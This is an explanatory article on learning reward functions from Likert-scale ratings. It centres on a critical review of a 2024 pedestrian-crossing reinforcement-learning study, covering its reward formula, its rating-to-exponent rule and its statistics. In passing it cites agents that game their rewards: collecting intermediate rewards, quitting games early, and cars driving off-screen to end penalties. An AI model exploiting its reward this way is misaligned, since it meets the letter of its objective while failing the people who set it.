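# Learning a reward from Likert-scale ratings of an agent's behaviour

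## Rewards, comparisons and rating scales

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for many tasks, such as driving considerately, nobody knows how to write the reward as a formula. Researchers have therefore tried to infer it from people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. Most of them ask people which of two behaviours is better. A smaller group asks people to rate one behaviour at a time on a graded scale, like those in customer surveys, and computes the reward from the ratings. Richard Fox and Elliot Ludvig did this in 2024 with 124 people, who crossed a simulated road in front of a learning car and rated how safely it drove.

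### The agent and its reward

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian who is stepping off the kerb. The *state* is the situation at one moment: where the car is, how fast it is going and where the pedestrian stands. The agent chooses an *action*, such as braking or steering left, and the next state depends partly on that action and partly on what the pedestrian does. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one whole run past the pedestrian, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory.

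At every step the *reward function* gives the agent a number. The sum of these numbers along a trajectory is the *return*:

R = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Three steps with a reward of −1 each give a return of −3 if γ is 1, and −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 if γ is 0.9. The same policy will meet pedestrians who behave differently, so training changes the policy to raise the average return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives these standard definitions in full.

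A designer writing a reward function for "drive so that pedestrians feel safe" might start by subtracting 1 point for every step until the car arrives and 100 points for hitting someone. With γ at 1, a car that speeds past just in front of a pedestrian and arrives after 20 steps has a return of −20. A car that slows down, lets the pedestrian cross and arrives after 26 steps has a return of −26, so training favours the first. If the designer adds a penalty for coming within two metres, the car can then learn to pass at full speed at 2.1 metres. The designer can go on adding terms for late braking, swerving and speed near the kerb. Each new term has to be weighted against all the others, and the car's sensors still don't measure the pedestrian's feeling of safety, which the terms are supposed to stand in for.

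Designers often add terms to a reward function to guide learning, but these terms can reward behaviour that tends to accompany success rather than success itself. Kaufmann and colleagues list agents that gathered intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the practice of learning from human judgements to domains like these, where reward functions are hard to design.

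A good driver could demonstrate what to do, and the agent could infer a reward from the example through inverse reinforcement learning. But the pedestrian's judgement is the one that matters here, and a pedestrian may not know how to drive. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. The pedestrian could instead give the reward at each step, but this is impractical because these agents may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The usual solution is to collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a function that predicts them, and use that function, called a *reward model*, to compute the reward from then on.

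### Learning from comparisons

In the commonest arrangement a rater watches two clips, A and B, and picks the better one. To get from such choices to a reward, researchers need an assumption about how choices depend on returns, and nearly all of them take it from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Suppose clip A has a return of 2 and clip B a return of 1. Then R(B) − R(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that the rater picks A is 1/1.37, or 0.73. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 in favour of A gives 0.95. Under this model, raters sometimes make mistakes, and they make more of them when the two clips have similar returns.

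Fitting reverses this process. The raters' choices are known and the returns are not, so a computer adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. In the example, the loss is 0.31 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.73) if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Less probable choices therefore change the reward model more.

The formula depends only on the difference between the returns. Returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, as do −50 and −51. Comparisons can therefore show which of two drives was better, but not whether either was acceptable.

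Two research groups independently introduced learning from comparisons in 2011. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled it up to deep learning, with neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. The agent acts and learns from the current reward model while the system sends a rater pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and refits the reward model as answers come in. The rater can also call a tie, which counts half for each clip, or decline to compare, in which case the system drops the pair. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious, the team corrected the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability from going above 0.95.

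The raters were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically spent three to five seconds on each pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agent close to its performance with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned substantially on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. The more telling demonstration was a one-legged simulated robot that learned to do backflips, a task for which no reward function was available. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, though the researchers made these comparisons themselves. Collecting comparisons throughout training also mattered. When the team gathered them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to long rallies.

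Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. However, Kaufmann and colleagues note that a single comparison carries little information and that the two behaviours have to be roughly comparable. A pedestrian who has just crossed in front of a car has experienced one encounter. To compare it with another, which may have begun with the car further away or on the other side, the pedestrian has to remember the first and discount the differences. Rating a single encounter avoids this, but it gives the rater no built-in point of reference, so the rater has to decide what counts as "safe" and keep to that standard from one rating to the next.

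### What a Likert scale is

The graded scale comes from survey research. In 1932 the American social psychologist Rensis Likert proposed measuring attitudes by asking people how far they agreed with each of a set of statements, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The words attached to the points are called *verbal anchors*. Some scales label every point and others only the two ends. The middle option, "undecided" in Likert's version, is the *neutral midpoint*. For the car, a seven-point scale might run from −3 (very unsafe) through 0 to +3 (very safe).

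The best number of points for a rating scale is not settled. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) reviewed the literature for robotics researchers. They found one study in which scales of four points or fewer were the least reliable and scales of seven to nine the most, and another that saw no further gain above six. They recommend five to nine points. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a guide to scale development, recommends seven points for scales that run between two opposites, such as unsafe and safe.

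It is also hard to decide whether the scale should have a midpoint. A rater who felt neither safe nor unsafe has to invent an opinion if there isn't one. But if there is, bored raters can choose it to avoid deciding, and their 0 looks the same as a 0 from someone who felt neutral. Schrum and colleagues leave the choice to the researcher's judgement, but suggest there is a case for dropping the midpoint once people have interacted with the robot and should have formed a view.

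Strictly speaking, a single question with seven possible answers is a Likert *item*, and the row of possible answers is its response format. A Likert *scale* is the whole set of related items, whose scores the researcher adds up. For example, a questionnaire on trust in robots might ask separately whether robots make poor teammates, whether they decide well and whether they are pleasant to people. The sum measures trust better than any one answer, because random errors in the single answers tend to average out and because trust has several sides. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items for anything so complex. They also reserve the term "Likert" for statements that people agree or disagree with. A line between two opposites, such as sad and happy, is a *semantic differential*, so by that standard a rating from "very unsafe" to "very safe" is one semantic-differential item.

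Few researchers reserve the term "Likert scale" for a sum of several items. Of the 110 papers that Schrum and colleagues reviewed from four years of the main human-robot interaction conference, 29% called a single item a Likert scale, and only three both designed and tested their scales properly. In work on training agents, too, a "Likert rating" can mean a single judgement on one graded line. This loose usage is harmless as long as nobody assumes a single answer is as reliable as a summed scale.

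Interpreting the numbers is a harder problem. In the 1940s, the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the distinction between *ordinal* and *interval* measurement. An ordinal measurement gives only an order. The usual example is mineral hardness, where a mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. An interval measurement has equal steps, as with degrees Celsius. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a table in which the median is the appropriate average for ordinal data, and the arithmetic mean becomes appropriate only with interval data.

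Suppose two raters give car A +1 and +1, and give car B −1 and +2. Car A looks better, with a mean of 1 against 0.5. But suppose these raters see the step from +1 to +2 as a large one, so that on a true scale of felt safety −1 stands for −1, +1 for 1, and +2 for 4. The order of the points is unchanged, yet the means are now 1 for car A and 1.5 for car B. Someone reporting a survey can avoid this problem by using medians. A reinforcement-learning agent can't do so as easily, because the return is a sum of rewards and training raises its average. If the designer uses ratings as rewards, the assumed spacing of the points can therefore determine which policy scores higher.

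Schrum and colleagues collect evidence that single Likert items are ordinal, since people generally do not perceive the points as equally far apart. Researchers disagree about what this means for the analysis. *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable* describes two camps, one that uses methods needing only the order of the answers and one that assumes equal steps and applies the ordinary statistics of means. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticise the typology itself, arguing that people who still use it ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Even on their view, anyone who turns ratings into rewards has to choose a spacing between the points and justify it.

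"Likert feedback" can mean two different things. The rater may see one drive and give it a score, say −2, or see two drives and grade the preference between them, for example by saying that B was slightly safer or much safer than A. Kaufmann and colleagues treat the second kind as a refinement of the pairwise comparison, and cite 2021 work by Wilde and colleagues in which a number for the strength of the preference replaces the either-or choice. Like a plain comparison, "B was much safer than A" can be true even if both drives were very unsafe, whereas a rater who gives a drive −2 is judging that particular drive to be bad. From here on, *rating* means the first kind of feedback.

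### Learning from scores

Researchers were training agents from human scores before the 2017 work on comparisons. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, in which a human trainer watches the agent and sends it positive or negative signals as it acts. The agent learns to predict these signals and picks the action with the highest predicted signal. Kaufmann and colleagues describe TAMER as treating the signal as a sample of the *optimal action-value function*, the return expected from an action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. On this reading, the trainer's signal already accounts for an action's later consequences, so the agent doesn't need to add up future rewards. Christiano and colleagues note that TAMER was used in much simpler settings than theirs, where an agent could learn the policy fairly quickly.

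In 2016, Layla El Asri and colleagues introduced score-based inverse reinforcement learning, in which an expert gives each recorded trajectory one overall score instead of judging single actions. A least-squares regression then finds the reward function whose returns come closest to the scores. The trajectories can be good or bad, since the scores distinguish them. However, least squares treats the scores as interval measurements, so it penalises a one-point error equally anywhere on the scale.

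Two systems from 2024 returned to graded ratings. Rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), by White and colleagues, fits a reward model to ratings of single segments. Fox and Ludvig wrote a reward function by hand instead of fitting a reward model, and the pedestrian's rating directly sets an exponent in that function.

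## How a rating sets the reward in the pedestrian-crossing system

In *Assimilating human feedback from autonomous vehicle interaction in reinforcement learning models* (Fox and Ludvig, 2024), the pedestrian gives separate ratings after each encounter for how safe the car's speed, position and steering were. The reward function has one term each for speed, position and steering, and each rating sets the exponent on the matching term. Fox and Ludvig trained a policy for every combination of exponents before the experiment began, so the three ratings only select which policy drives the car next.

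### The simulator and the car

The simulator draws a two-dimensional road on a grid of 640 by 480 pixels, using Pygame, a set of Python modules for writing video games. The car has to cross the screen, in either direction, while the participant moves a pedestrian with the keyboard. Training doesn't need graphics, so the simulator can also run without them, reducing the scene to four rectangles: the car, the pedestrian and two stretches of road. The car's state consists of its own rectangle, the pedestrian's rectangle and the coordinates of the destination, and doesn't include which way the pedestrian is looking.

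At each time step the car has 25 possible actions. It can stay where it is or move in any of eight compass directions at 1, 2 or 3 pixels per step. Its braking and turning are not limited, so it can stop or reverse direction from one step to the next, which no real car can do. The pedestrian moves at no more than 2 pixels per step. Fox and Ludvig argue that the faster car therefore always has an action that avoids a collision.

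A run, or *episode*, ends when the car reaches its destination, hits the pedestrian or runs out of time. The time limit in steps is one more than the distance to the destination in pixels, which is just enough for a car that goes straight there at the lowest speed. No episode lasts longer than 641 steps.

The car chooses its actions with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the state and outputs 25 numbers, one for each action. Each number estimates the action's optimal action-value, the return to expect if the car takes that action and acts optimally afterwards. The trained car takes the action with the highest number. Training corrects the estimates one step at a time. Suppose the network's estimate for some action is −25. The car takes the action, receives a reward of −0.5 and arrives in a state where the highest estimate is −20. If later rewards count in full, a better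 estimate for the action is −20.5, so the training program adjusts the network to move its estimate closer to that value. After many corrections, the estimates for early states reflect a collision or an arrival many steps later.

Fox and Ludvig needed a deep network because the system has too many states for a table with one row per state. The car and the pedestrian can each be at any of 307,200 pixels, which makes about 94 billion pairs of positions, and no training run could visit them all. They kept the method as simple as they could so that it would be easier to tell how a change in the reward had affected the driving.

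Fox and Ludvig's early cars learned to drive off the screen. Every step had a negative reward and leaving the screen immediately ended the losses, so a car lost less by leaving than by completing the journey. The game-playing agents that quit early to avoid losing points did the same thing. Fox and Ludvig could have added a penalty for leaving, but every extra term makes it harder to see which behaviour the reward is producing. They instead used *action masking*, in which the simulator marks the actions in each state that would take the car off the screen and prevents the car from choosing them. Their software library, Stable Baselines3, had no masked version of DQN, so they adapted its code.

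### The three reward terms

The reward at each step is

r = v/v_max + (1 − d/d_max) + (1 − Δ/2π) − 3

Here v is the car's speed, d is its distance from the destination, and Δ is the angle it has just turned, in radians. Dividing by the largest possible value puts each of the three terms on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. Subtracting 3 makes 0 the highest possible reward.

A car that is halfway to its destination and going straight at full speed has terms of 1, 0.5 and 1, and a reward of −0.5. If it slows to 1 pixel per step and turns by 45 degrees at the same place, the terms become 0.33, 0.5 and 0.875, and the reward falls to −1.29. Fox and Ludvig keep the terms strictly above 0 to avoid numerical errors, but they do not explain how they raise the speed term of a stationary car, which would otherwise be exactly 0.

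Arrival and collision have their own rewards. Fox and Ludvig first describe the arrival reward as a bonus that brings the car's total to exactly 0, which taken literally would make all successful drives equally good. In their fuller description, the bonus brings the total to 0 for the most direct route, and other routes total less than 0. A collision ends the episode with a reward that they write as −∞. They argue that this causes no trouble in training because the car can always avoid colliding. But a car that is still learning will sometimes collide, and a network cannot learn from an infinite error, so the program probably used a large finite penalty.

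The steering term is also odd, because Fox and Ludvig let Δ run from 0 to a full circle. If the simulator always measures turns in the same direction, a 45-degree turn to one side lowers the term by 0.125, while the same turn to the other side counts as 315 degrees and lowers it by 0.875. If the simulator takes the smaller angle, no turn exceeds half a circle and the term never drops below 0.5, so bad steering can lower the reward only half as much as low speed can. The stated range suggests the first reading. The examples below use 45-degree turns that lower the term by 0.125, which is possible under either reading.

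The reward takes no account of the pedestrian except in a collision. A car that passes 2 pixels in front of someone earns as much as one that passes 100 pixels away, if the speed, remaining distance and steering are the same. On his university page, Fox describes an earlier survey of 136 people about a DQN car whose reward, unlike the 2024 one, fell as the car got closer to the pedestrian. The ratings can change how much the three existing terms matter, but they cannot add a fourth, even if every participant marks the car down for coming too close.

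For comparison, Fox and Ludvig trained a car with a fixed reward at every step, slightly lower when it left the road. Each car trained for 1.5 million episodes against a simulated pedestrian who walked across its path with some random movement. The car with the fixed reward took much longer to learn to head for its destination. This is expected, because a constant reward doesn't indicate the right direction until the car has reached the destination at least once by chance.

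### From a rating to a parameter

Economists use the word *utility* for what a quantity is worth to a particular person, as distinct from the quantity itself. Fox and Ludvig borrow the idea. They keep the three terms and bend each one with an exponent:

U = (speed term)^p₁ + (closeness term)^p₂ + (steering term)^p₃ − 3

Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged. An exponent above 1 lowers the values in between (0.5 squared is 0.25), and an exponent below 1 raises them (the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71). An exponent of 1 leaves the term as it was.

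A *utility parameter*, θ, controls each exponent, and the participant's rating sets it. Fox and Ludvig cut the seven-point scale, from −3 to +3, into five equal intervals, each 1.2 wide, which gives the following rule:

- If the rating is at least 1.8 in size, θ is 2 with the rating's sign.
- If it is smaller than that but at least 0.6 in size, θ is 1 with the rating's sign.
- Otherwise θ is 0.

Suppose a participant rates the car 0 for speed, −1 for position and −3 for steering. The three parameters are then 0, −1 and −2. A steering rating of −2 would also have produced a parameter of −2, and ratings of 2 and 3 both become 2. The scale lets people distinguish "safe" from "very safe", but the parameters don't preserve that distinction. The 343 possible sets of three ratings produce only 125 sets of parameters (5 × 5 × 5).

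Fox and Ludvig say they used seven points because a five-point scale would not have left an interval for 0. This is puzzling, since a scale from −2 to +2 includes 0 and would have matched the five parameters one to one. The extra points also push the parameters towards the extremes. Someone who used all seven points equally often would get −2 or 2 four times out of seven.

### The exponent in the printed formula

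So far p has stood for the exponent and θ for the parameter. The published formula uses θ itself as the exponent, which cannot be right if the rest of the description is correct.

A rating of 0 is supposed to leave the reward unchanged. Fox and Ludvig say that the formula gives the plain reward when θ is 0, but that would take an exponent of 1. Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so with all three parameters at 0, the printed formula gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0 in every state. The car would then get the same reward for racing to its destination as for wandering about.

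Negative parameters are worse because they give the lowest values of a term the most reward. Raising 0.5 to the power −1 gives 2, and raising 0.1 to the same power gives 10. If a participant rated the car's position −1, the car would earn more reward the further it stayed from its destination. Fox and Ludvig say that the transform keeps every term between 0 and 1 and preserves its order, but the printed formula does neither when the parameter is negative.

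Fox and Ludvig's caption to a plot of the curves compares "inversely valued" exponents with the straight line, which suggests pairs of reciprocals such as 2 and ½. The simplest rule that produces such pairs from the five parameters is an exponent of 2^θ, which gives ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4. This rule is a reconstruction that Fox and Ludvig do not state. The table shows what each version does to a term of 0.5.

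| Rating | Parameter θ | Term of 0.5, printed exponent θ | Reconstructed exponent 2^θ | Term of 0.5, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 or −2 | −2 | 4 | ¼ | 0.84 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | ½ | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| +2 or +3 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.06 |

The reconstructed version has the properties that Fox and Ludvig describe. A parameter of 0 restores the plain reward, every term stays between 0 and 1, and higher values of a term always earn more than lower ones. Other rules would also have these properties. For example, exponents of ⅓, ½, 1, 2 and 3 also form reciprocal pairs, and would turn 0.5 into 0.79 instead of 0.84 at the lowest rating. The choice of rule affects the size of each change, and hence the 125 trained policies, but not the general shape of the curves.

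With ratings of 0, −1 and −3, the reconstructed exponents are 1, ½ and ¼. Suppose a car is halfway to its destination, moves at 2 pixels per step and has just turned by 45 degrees. Its terms are 0.67, 0.5 and 0.875, and its plain reward is −0.96. The exponents change the terms to 0.67, 0.71 and 0.97, and the reward to −0.66. The printed formula would give +1.31 for the same moment. A positive reward at every step would encourage the car to stay on the road as long as possible, whereas Fox and Ludvig subtract 3 to make it hurry.

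### Which way a good rating pushes

A second difficulty concerns the sign. Fox and Ludvig want a good rating to raise the reward, which they say reinforces the current behaviour, and a bad rating to lower it, so that the car explores alternatives. They also say that positive ratings give convex curves and negative ratings concave ones. These statements conflict if the words have their usual sense, in which a convex curve, such as the square, lies below the straight line between its ends, and a concave curve, such as the square root, lies above it. With convex curves for good ratings, as in the table, a rating of +3 lowers a term of 0.5 to 0.06, and a rating of −3 raises it to 0.84.

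The most likely explanation is that Fox and Ludvig swapped the words "concave" and "convex". In their caption, the concave curve lowers rewards and has the stronger effect above 0.5, while the convex curve raises them and has the stronger effect below 0.5. This is false, since concave power curves raise rewards on this range. With the words exchanged, the caption is nearly right. At 0.75, squaring lowers the reward by 0.19 and taking the square root raises it by only 0.12, while at 0.25 squaring lowers it by 0.19 and taking the square root raises it by 0.25. The two effects are equal at about 0.38, not at 0.5. If "convex" means "bulging upwards" throughout, then good ratings do raise the reward, as intended, and the exponent is closer to 2^−θ than to 2^θ. The last column of the table would then rise from 0.06 at the lowest rating to 0.84 at the highest, instead of falling.

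In the plain reward, a 45-degree turn carries a penalty of 0.125. An exponent of ¼ cuts the penalty to 0.033, and an exponent of 4 raises it to 0.41. Suppose a participant rates the steering "very unsafe" because the car keeps swerving. Under 2^θ, the next car they meet will have trained with about a quarter of the usual penalty for turning. Under 2^−θ, it will have trained with more than three times the usual penalty, which seems to be what the participant wanted.

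But the opposite holds for speed. Moving at 1 pixel per step instead of 3 lowers the car's reward by 0.67 in the plain version, 0.24 with an exponent of ¼ and 0.99 with an exponent of 4. If the participant gave a low rating because the car was too fast, 2^θ helps by reducing the penalty for slow driving, while 2^−θ increases that penalty and pushes the next car to go faster. If the car was creeping along unpredictably and the participant wanted it to speed up, 2^−θ helps and 2^θ makes the problem worse. A rating of −3 for speed could mean either complaint, so no single rule about the sign can suit every participant. No positive exponent can make the car prefer a moderate speed for its own sake either, because the speed term is always highest at 3 pixels per step.

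Even with the sign settled, it isn't clear that raising the reward would reinforce anything. A DQN chooses between actions by comparing their estimated values, so if the rewards for braking and swerving both rise by 0.2, the comparison is unchanged. The exponents change how much more one action earns than another. Raising a term from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.1 to the plain reward, 0.17 after squaring and 0.05 after taking square roots. Squaring therefore gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale, while the square root mostly rewards moving away from very low values. Raising all the rewards together can still affect behaviour in one way, because smaller losses per step reduce the total loss over a long journey and give the car less reason to hurry.

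### Why the exponents can change the best drive

Fox and Ludvig say that the transform respects the optimum of the plain reward because it preserves the order within each term. This is true of a state in which all three terms equal 1, which has the highest possible reward, 0, for any positive exponents. But the car spends nearly all its time in states where it has to give up some of one term to get more of another, and there preserving the order within each term does not guarantee that the best choice stays the same.

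Suppose the car can choose between two manoeuvres that involve the same steering. The first has a speed term of 0.9 and a closeness term of 0.3, and the second has 0.6 and 0.55. In the plain reward, the first scores higher, by 1.2 to 1.15. An exponent of ½ replaces each term with its square root, and the second then scores higher, by 1.52 to 1.50. The first is still better on speed and the second on closeness, but the first's lead on speed has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.17, while the second's lead on closeness has shrunk only from 0.25 to 0.19. Square roots favour options that are moderately good on everything. Squaring the terms has the opposite effect, and would widen the first manoeuvre's overall lead from 0.05 to 0.24.

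The same reversal happens along a trajectory, because the return adds up rewards from different steps. If the same four numbers are one term's values at two successive steps, 0.9 then 0.3 in one drive and 0.6 then 0.55 in another, the first drive has the higher total without the square root and the second has the higher total with it. So changing a single exponent can change which drive is best, even if the other two exponents stay at 1.

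A well-known way of altering a reward does guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999 under the name *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and adds a bonus to the reward for each move from one state to the next:

bonus = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Let the potential be minus the distance to the destination in pixels, and let γ be 1. A car that moves from 300 pixels away to 297 gets a bonus of 3. If it backs off to 300 again, it loses the 3. Whatever route it takes, the bonuses on the way from 300 to 0 add up to 300, because every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. The total depends only on where the car starts and ends. As long as all endings have the same potential, every policy gains the same amount from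 a given start, and the best one remains the best. Learning can still go faster, since the car finds out at every step whether it is getting nearer. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that bonuses of this form are the only ones that carry the guarantee whatever the environment is like.

Fox and Ludvig's closeness term resembles a potential-based bonus, but it rewards the car at every step for being near the destination rather than for getting nearer. Suppose two cars each take 200 steps to arrive, but one lingers at the start and the other lingers just short of the destination. Potential-based bonuses would add up to the same total for both, whereas the closeness term gives the second car more. The exponents then change the amounts further.

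The experiment needs exponents that change the best policy. Potential-based shaping, which leaves it unchanged, suits a designer who already has the right reward and wants the agent to learn it faster, but Fox and Ludvig assume that the plain reward is not quite what pedestrians want. If their exponents had left the best policy unchanged, the 125 policies would all have driven equally well by the same standard once fully trained, and any differences in their ratings would have come from accidents of training.

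### How the ratings choose the next car

Fox and Ludvig first trained a policy on the plain reward. Starting from that policy, they trained each variant with its own exponents for a fixed number of further episodes, deliberately stopping before the policies had fully converged. A variant's driving therefore reflects both its exponents and how far it had moved from the plain policy when training ended. Fox and Ludvig do not say whether the plain policy that participants met also received the extra episodes. If it did not, a variant could drive better only because it had trained for longer.

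A participant first encounters a car driven by the plain policy, with all parameters at 0, for 10 to 25 seconds. After each encounter, the participant rates the safety of the car's speed, position and steering. The program converts the three ratings into three parameters, looks up the matching policy and uses it to drive the next car. Nobody tells the participant that the car has changed or why. The experiment has five blocks of ten encounters, and each block starts with the plain policy. In the seventh encounter of each block, either a researcher or the fixed-reward policy drives the car as a check. Since the first encounter of each block is also preset, ratings can determine the policy in at most 40 of the 50 encounters.

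No learning takes place during a session. The program does not use the ratings to train any network, and, unlike methods that pool many ratings, it does not fit a reward model to predict them. When the car seems to respond to the participant's complaints, the program has switched from one already trained policy to another. Each time, the participant gives the program three numbers, each of which can take only five values after the rule is applied.

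In many systems that learn from human feedback, someone has to work out which of an agent's actions earned the praise or blame, a problem known as *temporal credit assignment*. Fox and Ludvig spare participants this work because each rating covers the whole encounter and the training has already dealt with the individual steps. Participants also rate three aspects separately, so the program can determine which exponent to change, which it could not do from one overall score.

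The loop's weakness is that the rule, as written, sets each parameter from the latest rating alone, without using the previous parameter. Suppose a participant dislikes the plain car's steering and rates it −1. The next car has a steering parameter of −1, and the participant likes it and rates it +2. The rule then sets the parameter to 2, at the far end of the range, and so replaces the car the participant liked. But if a car with a steering parameter of −2 gets another −3, and the other two ratings also stay the same, the rule produces the same car again. The loop settles on a policy when the ratings translate into the parameters it already has, and that need not be the policy with the highest ratings.

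Adjusting each parameter slightly from its previous value would avoid these jumps and make the system less sensitive to careless answers. Fox and Ludvig call their ratings very noisy and warn against reading much into any single one, yet their loop uses just three single ratings to set the parameters for the whole of the next encounter. They cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues that did something similar to this gradual adjustment, using people's preferences to compute the direction in which to adjust the utility parameters.

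Preparing every policy in advance also limits how many terms the reward can have. Three terms with five settings each need 125 policies. Adding a term for the distance to the pedestrian would raise this to 625, and six terms would need 15,625. Fox and Ludvig describe the participant as in effect carrying out a grid search, a systematic trial of combinations of settings, but with at most 40 choices, each person can try less than a third of the current 125. They suggest training on the fly, so that the program trains only the policies selected through the ratings, but this would need enough computing power to retrain a car while the pedestrian waits.

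## What the experiment with 124 participants found

Participants' safety ratings rose during the first ten encounters and then levelled off, still on the unsafe side of neutral. Fox and Ludvig take the rise as evidence that their system responded to feedback. But some of the rise could have had other causes. Every participant's ratings influenced the choice of cars, so there was no control group for comparison.

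### How the experiment ran

The participants were University of Warwick students who took part for course credit and knew nothing about the task beforehand. Up to 12 at a time sat at partitioned computers in a psychology laboratory and were told not to communicate. Sessions lasted up to half an hour. Students are mostly young and healthy, and people who walk slowly or see poorly might have different ideas about how a safe car drives.

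Each participant had 50 encounters with the car. The three rating scales were labelled only at the ends, with "unsafe" and "safe". After each encounter, participants also judged how likely it was that an automated system, rather than a person, had driven the car. Each participant gave 200 answers, and together they gave 18,600 safety ratings.

Each block of ten encounters began with the plain car, so every participant had the same reference point five times. The seventh encounter in each block used a human-driven or fixed-reward car, regardless of the participant's earlier ratings. The program also gave the car one of eight colours at random, because people might associate red cars with sportiness and therefore with risk. Colour made no detectable difference.

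### How the ratings changed

The median speed rating stayed at 0. The median ratings for position and steering both started at −1 and improved straight after the first encounter. The overall median rose from −1.33 to −0.66 over the first ten encounters. Fox and Ludvig appear to have calculated it by averaging each person's three ratings, since these medians are multiples of a third. For example, someone who rated the first car −1, −2 and −1, and the tenth car 0, −1 and −1, would have moved by this amount.

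The overall median at the start is lower than the average of the medians for the separate questions. Those medians were 0, −1 and −1, which average −0.67, the same as the overall median after ten encounters. This isn't necessarily an error, because the median of people's averages can differ from the average of the medians. But the size of the rise depends heavily on the starting figure.

Fox and Ludvig tested the rise with a Z test, which divides a difference by the amount it would typically vary by chance. The result was −2.85 (p = 0.005), so if nothing had really changed, a difference this large would turn up in about one in 200 such experiments. The rise is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but it may be smaller than the medians suggest. The standard deviations were 0.77 at the start and 0.92 at the end, so with 124 people, a rise of 0.67 in the mean would have given a Z of about 6,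 even if each person's two ratings were unrelated. If Fox and Ludvig compared means, as a Z test normally does, a Z of 2.85 corresponds to a rise of about 0.3 points. The median can move further than the mean because it nearly always lands on a multiple of a third.

The test also assumes that the points on the rating scale are equally spaced, which ordinal ratings don't guarantee. A sign test would avoid this assumption by counting how many people rated the tenth car above the first and how many rated it below.

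Fox and Ludvig also compared the first and last encounters within each block. Ratings improved significantly in the first two blocks but not in the last three, and most of the improvement in the experiment came in the first block.

### The fixed-reward and human-driven cars

The cars in the seventh encounters put the improvement in perspective. The table gives the overall medians.

| Car | Median rating |
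|---|---|
| Start of the first ten encounters | −1.33 |
| End of the first ten encounters | −0.66 |
| Fixed-reward car | −0.33 |
| All cars driven by learned policies | −0.67 |
| Human-driven car | 1.67 |

The car trained on a fixed reward did slightly better than the cars that the participants' ratings had selected. This is a problem for the method, because the fixed reward doesn't include smooth steering or speed. Fox and Ludvig report a significant difference between the fixed-reward car and the others (Z = −4.27, p = 0.00002), but then contradict this by concluding that participants saw no discernible difference. If the test is correct, the medians imply that participants preferred the car trained without their ratings.

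The fixed-reward car and the plain car each trained for 1.5 million episodes. The 125 policies started from the plain car's policy and trained further, so the fixed-reward car did not have the advantage of longer training. However, Fox and Ludvig deliberately stopped training those policies before they converged, so each may have only partly adjusted to its new exponents. The comparison therefore can't show that a fixed reward is better in general, only that ten rounds of feedback did not produce a car that people rated above a simple alternative.

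Human drivers did far better, with medians of 1 for speed and 2 for both position and steering. These ratings are in the upper half of the scale, so the learned policies did not score low because participants were unwilling to call any car in such a crude simulator safe. The learned policies levelled off more than two points below the human drivers.

Fox and Ludvig report the same statistic (−4.27) and p-value (0.00002) for the comparison between human-driven and learned cars as for the comparison with the fixed-reward car. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, because they also report a Z of 20 for a one-sided test of the human comparison, and one-sided and two-sided tests of the same difference should have the same Z apart from its sign. A Z near 20 also fits the medians, which differ by 2.34 points. With 124 ratings in each set, that gap gives a Z of about 20 if each set has a standard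 deviation of 0.9. The human drivers' advantage is therefore secure despite the mistake.

Fox and Ludvig suggest that people may prefer human-like driving. The experiment gives little support for this, because the human drivers were also more competent. Many learned policies got close to their destination and then wandered, typically up the screen and back to the centre. An experiment could isolate such a preference only if participants compared a human with an automated car that drove equally well.

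### Who people thought was driving

Participants had to guess from the driving alone whether a person or an automated system was in control. In a previous experiment that Fox and Ludvig cite, people mostly took highly rated driving as a sign of automation. This time, the answers for the human-driven cars formed two clusters, one attributing the good driving to an automated system and the other to a person.

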